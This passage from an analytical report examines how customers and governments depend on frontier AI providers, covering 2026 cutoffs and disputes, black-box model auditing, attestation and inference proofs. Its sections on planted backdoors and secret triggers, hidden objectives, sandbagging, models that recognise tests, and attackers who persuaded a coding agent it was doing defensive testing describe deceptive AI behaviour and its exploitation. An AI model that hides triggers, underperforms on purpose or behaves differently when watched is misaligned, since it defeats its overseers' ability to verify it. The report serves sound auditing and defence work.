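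Customers got back a slightly different product. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced this and notifies users when a request is passed to the older model.

### What customers could find out

Customers had no notice. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said that the models were unavailable because of a government order and that its other models still worked. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible, but did not say how long the suspension would last. Customers could not tell whether Anthropic had grounds to expect a quick resolution or was only hoping for one.

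A foreign customer also had no obvious place to appeal. Under the letter, Anthropic had to apply for licences, so the Portuguese hospital would have had to rely on Anthropic to argue its case. American customers could at least complain to Congress. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, asked Lutnick about what looked like a significant new use of export controls. Kessler answered the House committee in July, after access to the models had been restored.

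To help prevent jailbreaks, Anthropic had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 at launch so that it could investigate attacks. Better monitoring may make a home state less likely to order a cutoff, but it also leaves a hospital's notes on the provider's machines for a month, during which the provider could be legally required to hand them over.

The withdrawal probably did little practical harm to most users. Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers can have come to rely on it, and they could return to the model they had used the week before. People defending networks with Mythos 5 had more to lose. Axios wrote in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. A sudden order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would test dependents much more severely, but this has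 not yet happened.

### From cutoff to early access

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Allied governments had an early chance to raise the matter with Lutnick at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, but the "trusted partners" he approved nine days later were all American. At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government when Glasswing's international partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

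An access list has some advantages for an ally on it. The ally knows it has access, and the home state would have to remove it from the list to cut it off, which is more visible and more awkward than leaving it out at the start. But the home state still decides who is on the list, so an ally that argues with Washington over tariffs may worry about losing its place, even if nobody has threatened to remove it.

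The government was also gaining influence over the release of models that customers did not yet have. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that the process was not quite optimal.

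A delayed release hurts customers less than a cutoff, because nobody has to replace a working system, but it is much harder to detect. OpenAI's customers knew about the government's request because the company disclosed it. According to Bove, Politico reported that the administration had also asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, resisted. If he had agreed, the company could have blamed a technical problem, and customers would have had little reason to suspect that the government was involved. Dependents who count only public orders will therefore miss some of the home state's interventions.

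Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* mainly criticized the lack of a set process for American approval of frontier models. Anthropic also wanted a set process, and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

### When the firm decides

On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool in which software developers choose among models from several companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract to supply Cursor, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. No government had ordered OpenAI to do this. The contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

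OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken its terms before. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. That violation involved distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A provider cannot easily see what a customer does with the answers it receives, so OpenAI judged SpaceX by the record of Musk's companies, much as the hospital has to judge its provider by its record.

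Cursor was much better placed than Anthropic's customers had been in June. It had a stated reason, a date and 76 days' notice, which OpenAI said was the longest the contract allowed. That would have been plenty for Hospital A, which needed two weeks to switch, but not for Hospital B, which needed 39 weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explained that developers who wanted OpenAI's models could also buy access directly and connect it to Cursor, or go through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon.

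Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of the company's traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had reason to play down the threat, but if the figure is roughly right, a cutoff would have done Cursor little harm. He also said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But OpenAI's contract let it cancel if Cursor's owner changed, so it had evidently never promised to be neutral about who owned its customers.

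The shutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal kept OpenAI's models in the product and added its most capable one, Astra. OpenAI's August notice had also said that Cursor would get no future models, and this milder sanction apparently did take effect for about three months.

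It is unclear why OpenAI changed its mind. It mentioned technical progress and stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs, but gave no details. TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX might want OpenAI as a data-centre customer, and Clubic repeated both claims as speculation. Either motive would fit the earlier calculation, in which a provider holds back if the future business is worth enough. If OpenAI did get reliable protection against distillation, it solved a difficult verification problem, and other companies would benefit from knowing how. But outsiders cannot tell whether it did so or simply made a commercial deal with new wording about safeguards.

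### When the state is the dependent

The US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the department demanded that Claude be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises that account from a company court filing.

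On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The defence department used a rarely invoked security law, although it could have wound down its contracts through ordinary procurement, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out. An ordinary customer, such as a Portuguese hospital, can stop buying from a provider it distrusts but can't order the provider's other customers to stop.

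Anthropic had little more warning than its customers would have in June. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that one formal determination, dated 3 March, did not reach it until 19 March.

The government's case rested partly on the fear that a company might use its control over its model against the military. Outside supporters made the same argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

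That fear could be about several abilities. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse certain tasks before delivering it, and openly does so. It could also add new restrictions to a later version. The most alarming possibility is that it could disable or alter a copy the military was already using, because a department can plan around a refusal it knows about, but hardly around a model that stops working during an operation.

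Two courts considered the designations under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of them. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". She found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them.

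On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the department thought the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges relied on Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought them irrelevant under this law. They also read the statute's word "manipulate" broadly, to include arranging or controlling a product.

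Under that reading, the judges hardly needed to decide whether Anthropic could reach into a deployed system, because the restrictions it had openly built in beforehand were enough. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought honest and open restrictions were not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. Anthropic argues that the majority extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to practically every government contractor. It also says that the designation was retaliation for its views on AI safety and that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections for the accused company.

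On the reported findings, neither court established that Anthropic would or could secretly disable a model that the military was running. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers told the California court that the designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The department could still forbid that separately, but the lawyers' position suggests a fairly relaxed view of some of the risk, since software written by Claude would be an obvious place to look for sabotage.

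Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government urged the judges to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

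The majority's approach resembles the realists' advice to judge others by what they could do, not by what they seem to intend. Applied consistently, it would give foreign governments good grounds to exclude American AI, because nearly every frontier provider trains its models to refuse some requests and the home state can put pressure on the provider. The June order shows how useful a provider's control over its models can be to the home state. Hegseth had treated Anthropic's control as a danger, but three months later Lutnick relied on it. Anthropic could obey him that evening only because it could switch its models off.

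### Is a quick reversal reassuring?

A state or firm that depends on frontier models could take comfort from the events of June. The government caused trouble for American users, for its allies and for one of the country's most valuable companies, and it backed down within three weeks. The published conditions also fit the danger it had cited. They cover jailbreaks, testing and misuse, and they don't mention the two restrictions that the defence department had been trying to remove. A government that only wanted leverage over Anthropic could have asked the company to drop those restrictions.

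The less comforting view is that the government got what it wanted. It obtained commitments covering future models, kept the power to reimpose the controls, and showed that it can stop a frontier model worldwide with one letter. Bove considers another shutdown a continuing risk to Anthropic's plan to go public.

Some rough numbers show why the reversal can't settle the matter. Suppose a dependent starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that its home state uses security as a pretext for gaining leverage. A sincere government would lift the controls after winning security commitments with probability 0.8, say, and an opportunistic one with probability 0.7, since it too would have won something. After seeing that outcome, the dependent should lower its suspicion to

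0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

It has learned almost nothing about motives. If the government had lifted the controls unconditionally, and a sincere government had been five times as likely to do that as an opportunistic one, the suspicion would have fallen to about 5 per cent. These probabilities are guesses, but the small change in the first case doesn't depend much on them, because both kinds of government would be fairly happy with the deal.

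The short cutoff is also weak evidence of which customers are safe. Suppose it had taken away the only model that Hospitals A and B used. At €100,000 a week, Hospital B would have lost about €271,000 in 19 days. Hospital A would have switched after two weeks and lost about €204,000, plus whatever it cost to switch back. The two would have seemed almost equally well prepared, but after 39 weeks B would have lost about ten times as much as A.

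## What can a customer learn by testing a model from outside?

Customers of Fable 5 knew within hours that they had lost it. But if a provider quietly replaced the model behind the hospital's prescription checker, the hospital would have to discover this itself, usually by sending the model questions and studying the answers. This is a black-box test, in which the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. The hospital might use one to find out whether it received the model it paid for, whether that model has changed since, and whether it behaves differently for the hospital than for other customers.

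### Is this the model I was sold?

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but the answers are unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that models could usually give their family name and developer, but fewer than 5 per cent of their answers about their size or numerical precision were right. Other models often claimed to be Meta's Llama when given a hidden instruction to do so.

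Exams are not much better at detecting the substitution that would tempt a provider most, which is replacing the model with a compressed copy. Providers can compress a model by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) to make it cheaper to run. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, a large Llama model scored 78.2 per cent and its compressed copy scored 77.8 per cent.

Statistical tests do better because they compare how a service answers the same question many times. A model picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, so its answers vary, but they vary in a characteristic way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test on this. The tester asks a service to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each, and does the same with a copy of the model known to be genuine. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester then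 counts the positions at which both have the same token, and calculates

D = S(genuine, genuine) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(genuine, service),

where S is the average number of matches. Suppose two genuine answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a genuine answer and a service answer also match in 12, D is 0 and the two sources look like the same model. If they match in only 9, D is 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester shuffles the answers into two arbitrary piles a thousand times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a D that large, the tester concludes that the models differ.

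The test wrongly flags a genuine model about one time in twenty at that threshold. In simulations with 250 answers, it detected compressed and watermarked models 77 per cent of the time in the median case, but it detected the mildest compression much less often. In summer 2024 Gao's team ran it, with a stricter threshold, on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different developer's model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team published its code, so others can repeat the audit.

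A difference between a service's answers and those expected from the advertised model does not prove deception. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) traced one apparent substitution to a missing space. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and an older test flagged the service in every trial. When they restored the space, the test flagged it in 21 per cent of trials.

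In one test, the customer sends the service 100 ordinary questions, once each, and has a genuine copy of the model answer each question 100 times. For each question, the customer then ranks the service's answer among the genuine ones by how unlikely the genuine model is to produce its words. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The test reliably caught hidden instructions that removed a model's safeguards and detected retraining at an early stage, but it missed lightly compressed copies of two of the three models.

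A provider can also cheat only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a compressed model, the Gao test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, as often as it would for an honest provider, so it would not deter cheating at that level. More samples would help, but when only 20 per cent of the answers are substituted, D shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its full size, so the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers, or 6,250 instead of 250. That would still cost less than $25 at 2024 prices. But a test that sensitive would also detect harmless differences in chips and software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own machines, with the randomness turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly.

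Extra samples do not help if the provider recognises the test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method was robust against a determined provider, and suggested relying instead on attestation, meaning signed statements from the chips.

These tests also need a genuine copy, which outsiders can have only if the weights are public. For closed models, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the developer's own service as the reference and test resellers against it. They send five prompts, 50 times each, that ask for a simple choice, such as a random number from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so comparing the tallies can tell them apart. In the four cases where they analysed costs, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time and cost between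 $0.003 and $0.048 per audit. In these cases one model was swapped for another, from a set of 16, which is easier to detect than light compression. The test can also flag a reseller that has only changed the settings.

Customers have good reason to test resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial services that offered access to models such as GPT-5, and found signs that they misrepresented the model at some endpoints. *AgentProv* (2026) extends such tests to AI agents by comparing which tools they choose, also against a trusted reference.

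The hospital, however, buys directly from the developer. The developer's own service is the reference, so the hospital has nothing independent to compare that service with. The hospital can't tell from outside whether the model it first received was the one the developer had tested and described.

### Has it changed?

The hospital can use the first answers it receives as a reference for later ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do this with few tokens. They set the model's randomness to its lowest level, where most prompts produce the same first token every time. They then search for unusual prompts on which two tokens are so nearly tied that both still appear. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that only one appears.

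Suppose the hospital saw both tokens about equally often in 50 answers in the spring. If an update has broken the tie, all the new answers will be the same. But answers from an unchanged model can also match by chance, with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25 for three answers and 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, for ten. Even with ten answers per check, hourly checks would produce about 17 false alarms a year. If the hospital waits for two alarms in a row, and successive checks are independent, it should see a false alarm only about once in 30 years.

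Chauvin and colleagues collect three answers to each of five such prompts and measure how far the answers have shifted overall. On a benchmark of small, deliberate model changes, their method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The next-best black-box method scored 0.61 at the same cost. They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that in one of these cases the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The services were mostly cheap, so this is weak evidence of how often frontier providers change their models. The method also fails when no tied prompts are found, which happened with about a fifth of the 131 services in a later search.

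A provider may not know that its model has changed, so an alarm from a customer's test is not evidence of bad faith. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected them. At the peak, they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

An alarm also does not identify what changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes its filters, default settings or infrastructure, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model behind the name. The hospital would want to know which had happened, because an audit of the old model might still be useful after version drift but would be of little use after product drift. The provider's public notes may not answer this, because providers may not announce a change and can edit the notes at any time. *Silent Updates*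 (2026) points out that compliance documents may then describe a different model from the one customers are using.

Detecting a change in a model also takes far fewer tests than finding out whether the change does any harm. Suppose the prescription checker used to miss 1 per cent of dangerous drug combinations and now misses 1.1 per cent, or one more in a thousand. The hospital would need to test each version on roughly 160,000 prescriptions with a known dangerous combination to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. If it has kept the old version's answers and can run the same prescriptions through the new version, 10,000 might be enough. It could expect about ten new misses, which would stand out if few cases had changed in the other direction.

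### Does it treat me differently?

To test for this, the hospital needs a second account under another identity. It could open one through a company with no visible link to it, send the same prompts from both accounts at the same times, and compare the answers, as Miao and colleagues compare a reseller's answers with a developer's. If the hospital suspects that the provider serves a worse model to everyone in Portugal, the second account has to appear to belong to a customer in another country.

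The difference may depend on what a request contains, not on who sends it. To test for that, the hospital should use one account and vary a single detail of the prompt. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published the results of a similar test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The model wrote code with security flaws in response to 19 per cent of ordinary requests, and 27 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggested that the increase might be an unintended side effect of the model's political training.

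Detecting a gap of that size with 80 per cent probability takes about 400 requests of each kind. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many. A hospital that runs 20 different tests for unequal treatment, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. It should therefore repeat any positive result with fresh prompts before it accuses anyone.

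### Rare behaviour and secret triggers

Customers may worry more about something a model does very rarely. If a behaviour appears in a fraction f of queries, n random queries will all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives the number of queries needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

The table shows the cost of that many queries at the September 2026 prices that Miao and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It is based on 2,000-token queries, 500-token answers, and a pharmacist reading one answer a minute.

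| How often the behaviour appears | Queries needed | Provider's charges | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | $3 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $27 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | $2,700 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | $27,000 | 50,000 hours |

Fifty thousand hours is about 28 years of full-time work. The hospital could automate the reading, but if the software recognised the behaviour only half the time, the hospital would need twice as many queries. Even if the model passes the test with 3,000 clean answers, the hospital can't rule out a fault that occurs slightly less than once in 1,000 prescriptions. At 200,000 prescriptions a year, such a fault could cause almost 200 errors.

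The arithmetic works only if the test queries resemble the ones that produce the behaviour. Someone who plants a behaviour can tie it to a trigger, such as a phrase that nobody would type by accident. If the trigger is a sequence of six words from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 30 billion years to try them all. Anyone who knew the phrase, though, could produce the behaviour every time. The hospital can directly test triggers that are easier to guess, such as a date, a minister's name or the hospital's own name.

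Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases a tester has no feasible way to find a trigger. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. A dishonest developer adds a signature checker to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. The classifier works normally unless the input has a valid signature hidden in its details, and then it gives whatever answer the developer wants. A tester who found an input on which the altered and original classifiers differed would in effect have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody who can only send queries will manage that in any realistic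 time.

That proof does not cover a tester who has the weights and might notice the checker. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data, because the developer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This construction assumes that a mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, and it applies to much simpler models than those the hospital uses. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) brought the idea closer to modern systems by building a cryptographic check into a language model's weights.

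These results show that such backdoors are possible, not that any company has planted one. A provider that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need a backdoor. It could send any request naming a particular patient to a different model, and random tests would miss this for the same reason they miss a backdoor. The hospital is more likely to catch the resulting error than the switch itself, for instance by having a pharmacist or another company's model check the riskiest prescriptions.

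### Do the weights help?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit quirks in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed quirk was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only query the model as a customer would, did not.

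Four teams are too few to support firm conclusions. The experiment also cannot show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, which included documents describing the quirks. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights without the data.

Later experiments have replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent working on the same model found the objective in 13 per cent of single investigations, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of many. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigating agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models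 to generate a wide variety of prompts. Access to the weights is therefore not always an advantage, at least for today's automated auditors. However, all these models had hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts could bring out. A customer does not know in advance whether a model has any such behaviour, or whether ordinary prompts would reveal it.

Hidden ability may be harder to find than a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers led by the UK's AI Security Institute trained several models, some of which deliberately performed badly under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones these were. Its black-box methods failed because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising but were also unreliable.

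### What governments have tested

Governments have more staff and computing power than a hospital, but their published tests of foreign models have mostly measured what the models can do and how easily people can misuse them. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. An American agency has an interest in making Chinese competitors look bad, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so others can check much of this.

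The UK institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. In one test, they gave it 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24 per cent. But it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41.

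A second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would probably get less help with an attack from those models than the scores suggest.

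This assessment measured offensive skill. A government considering Kimi K3 as a fallback would also want to know whether the model has a hidden trigger, whether it treats some countries' users differently, and whether Moonshot's own service runs the published weights. It cannot learn any of this from an exploit score. Moonshot itself disclosed that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when its instructions are ambiguous, and an exploit score does not measure that weakness either.

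### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that this made testing before release less reliable.

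There is some evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. In early 2026 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misconduct, but the model wrote so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment.

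Models can also mistake real use for a test. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, the attackers persuaded its coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The agent then did most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations.

One advantage the hospital has over a specialist laboratory is the large supply of realistic test questions in its own records. If it replaces the patients' names with invented ones and mixes old cases into the day's traffic, both the model and the provider will find them hard to tell from real work. Zhu and colleagues used real users' questions partly for this reason. The old cases have to be recent enough to look current, and they can't show how the model would respond to a kind of request the hospital has never made.

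## What can hardware and cryptography prove about a running model?

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. This method does not rely on the model's answers, so it avoids the problem of recognisable test questions.

### Attestation, step by step

The developer computes a fingerprint of the model by putting the weights, and the code that runs them, through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number. Changing one weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second model with the same number. The developer then publishes the fingerprint.

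When the provider starts a server, the machine computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded. The hospital sends the machine a new random number. The chip puts this number and the fingerprint into a report and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. The hospital checks that the signature is genuine, the report contains the number the hospital sent, and the fingerprint matches the published one.

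*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that fingerprints the model once, at start-up, because fingerprinting a large model for every letter would be slow. The system then signs a statement for each answer that ties that answer to the model, the input and the provider's standing instructions. The hospital could in principle use these statements to notice a change in the instructions without reading them.

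A provider could still attest one server and send the patients' notes to another. To prevent this, the attested software can create a key pair and put the public key in the signed report. If the hospital encrypts the notes with that key, only the attested server can read them.

A hospital that has completed these checks knows that the approved software started on a genuine chip. It can also detect any change to the weights immediately, without comparing sampled answers. But the fingerprint changes even when the provider only corrects a missing space, and it doesn't show how much a change matters. The hospital therefore has to rely on someone else's description of each new version when deciding whether to accept it.

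Attestation also can't show that the software is harmless. If the prescription checker misses a dangerous combination, or its developer has planted an undetectable backdoor, the signed report is still valid. A valid report doesn't guarantee that the service will continue, either. Fable 5's users lost the model on the evening of 12 June 2026, and would have lost it even if every report that day had been valid.

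### Trusting the chip maker instead

The hospital trusts the signature because the chip maker vouches for the key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how this works for Nvidia's Hopper chips, where the signing key, the device's identity key and certificates obtained through Nvidia's driver form a chain that the customer can check. The main processor needs a similar check. The servers tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) produced one report from the Intel processor and another from the Nvidia GPU.

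So the hospital now relies on Intel and Nvidia having designed their chips well and kept their master keys secret. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) writes that the hospital also relies on their firmware and on the chips not leaking secrets through side channels, such as the timing of operations. Song also writes that the method does not cover the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

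This is often a good trade, because Nvidia gains nothing if an AI company quietly serves hospitals a cheaper model. But Nvidia and Intel are American too, so the trade gives much less protection against the home state. Anyone who obtained a maker's signing keys, by theft or by legal order, could make an unprotected server pass as a protected one. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of restraint was 0.98 for the provider and 0.95 for the government. Attestation would mostly raise the provider's figure, which was already higher.

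### Confidential computing and the hospital's own keys

On an ordinary server, whoever runs the machine can read the patients' notes and the model's weights in memory. Confidential computing encrypts them in memory and on the connections between chips, even while the model is running. The AI chip releases the keys for a session only after the attestation checks succeed.

This protection no longer slows a model much if the server is well configured. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent of output on well-configured Nvidia Blackwell servers, and 30 to 40 per cent on badly configured ones. They assumed that the system was secure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives similar figures, with an overhead of under 7 per cent for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

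Confidential computing hides the notes from whoever operates the machine, which may be a cloud company. But the AI provider wrote the software inside, and the encryption can't stop that software from copying every note to a log and sending the log to the provider. An auditor therefore has to read the code around the model and confirm that it produces the attested fingerprint. The auditor can do this without the weights because that code is ordinary software.

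Providers have their own reasons to want the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes it as a way to protect both the company's weights and its users' data. But a service that hides the hospital's notes from the company also hides the attackers' prompts that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 was meant to preserve. The provider could run its misuse filters inside the protected area and receive only the conversations they flag, but the hospital would then want to know what the filters flag.

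Customers can also hold their own encryption keys. The hospital stores encrypted records on the provider's machines and keeps the key on its own premises. This protects the records in storage, but the hospital has to release the key or the decrypted text whenever it wants an answer from the model.

Attestation makes releasing the key much safer. The hospital can set up its own computer to give the key only to a machine with an approved fingerprint. If the home state then secretly orders the provider to copy the notes, the provider has to alter the software, which changes the fingerprint, and the hospital's computer withholds the key. The hospital sees the failure and can ask about it. This safeguard fails if the hospital approves every update automatically, as a busy IT department might. Withdrawing the key later does not recover copies that have already left the machine, and holding a key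 does not stop the provider from switching the service off.

Confidential computing depends on secure hardware. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat leading chip makers' trusted hardware by attaching cheap equipment to the server's memory. The provider, or the cloud company it rents from, has that access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD. Makers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Confidential computing is probably a good defence against a curious employee, but a hospital shouldn't count on it against a determined government.

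### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint, and attaches to each answer a file proving that those weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the file at any later time without having the weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 5,000 numbers, r, and test whether

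A × (B × r) = C × r,

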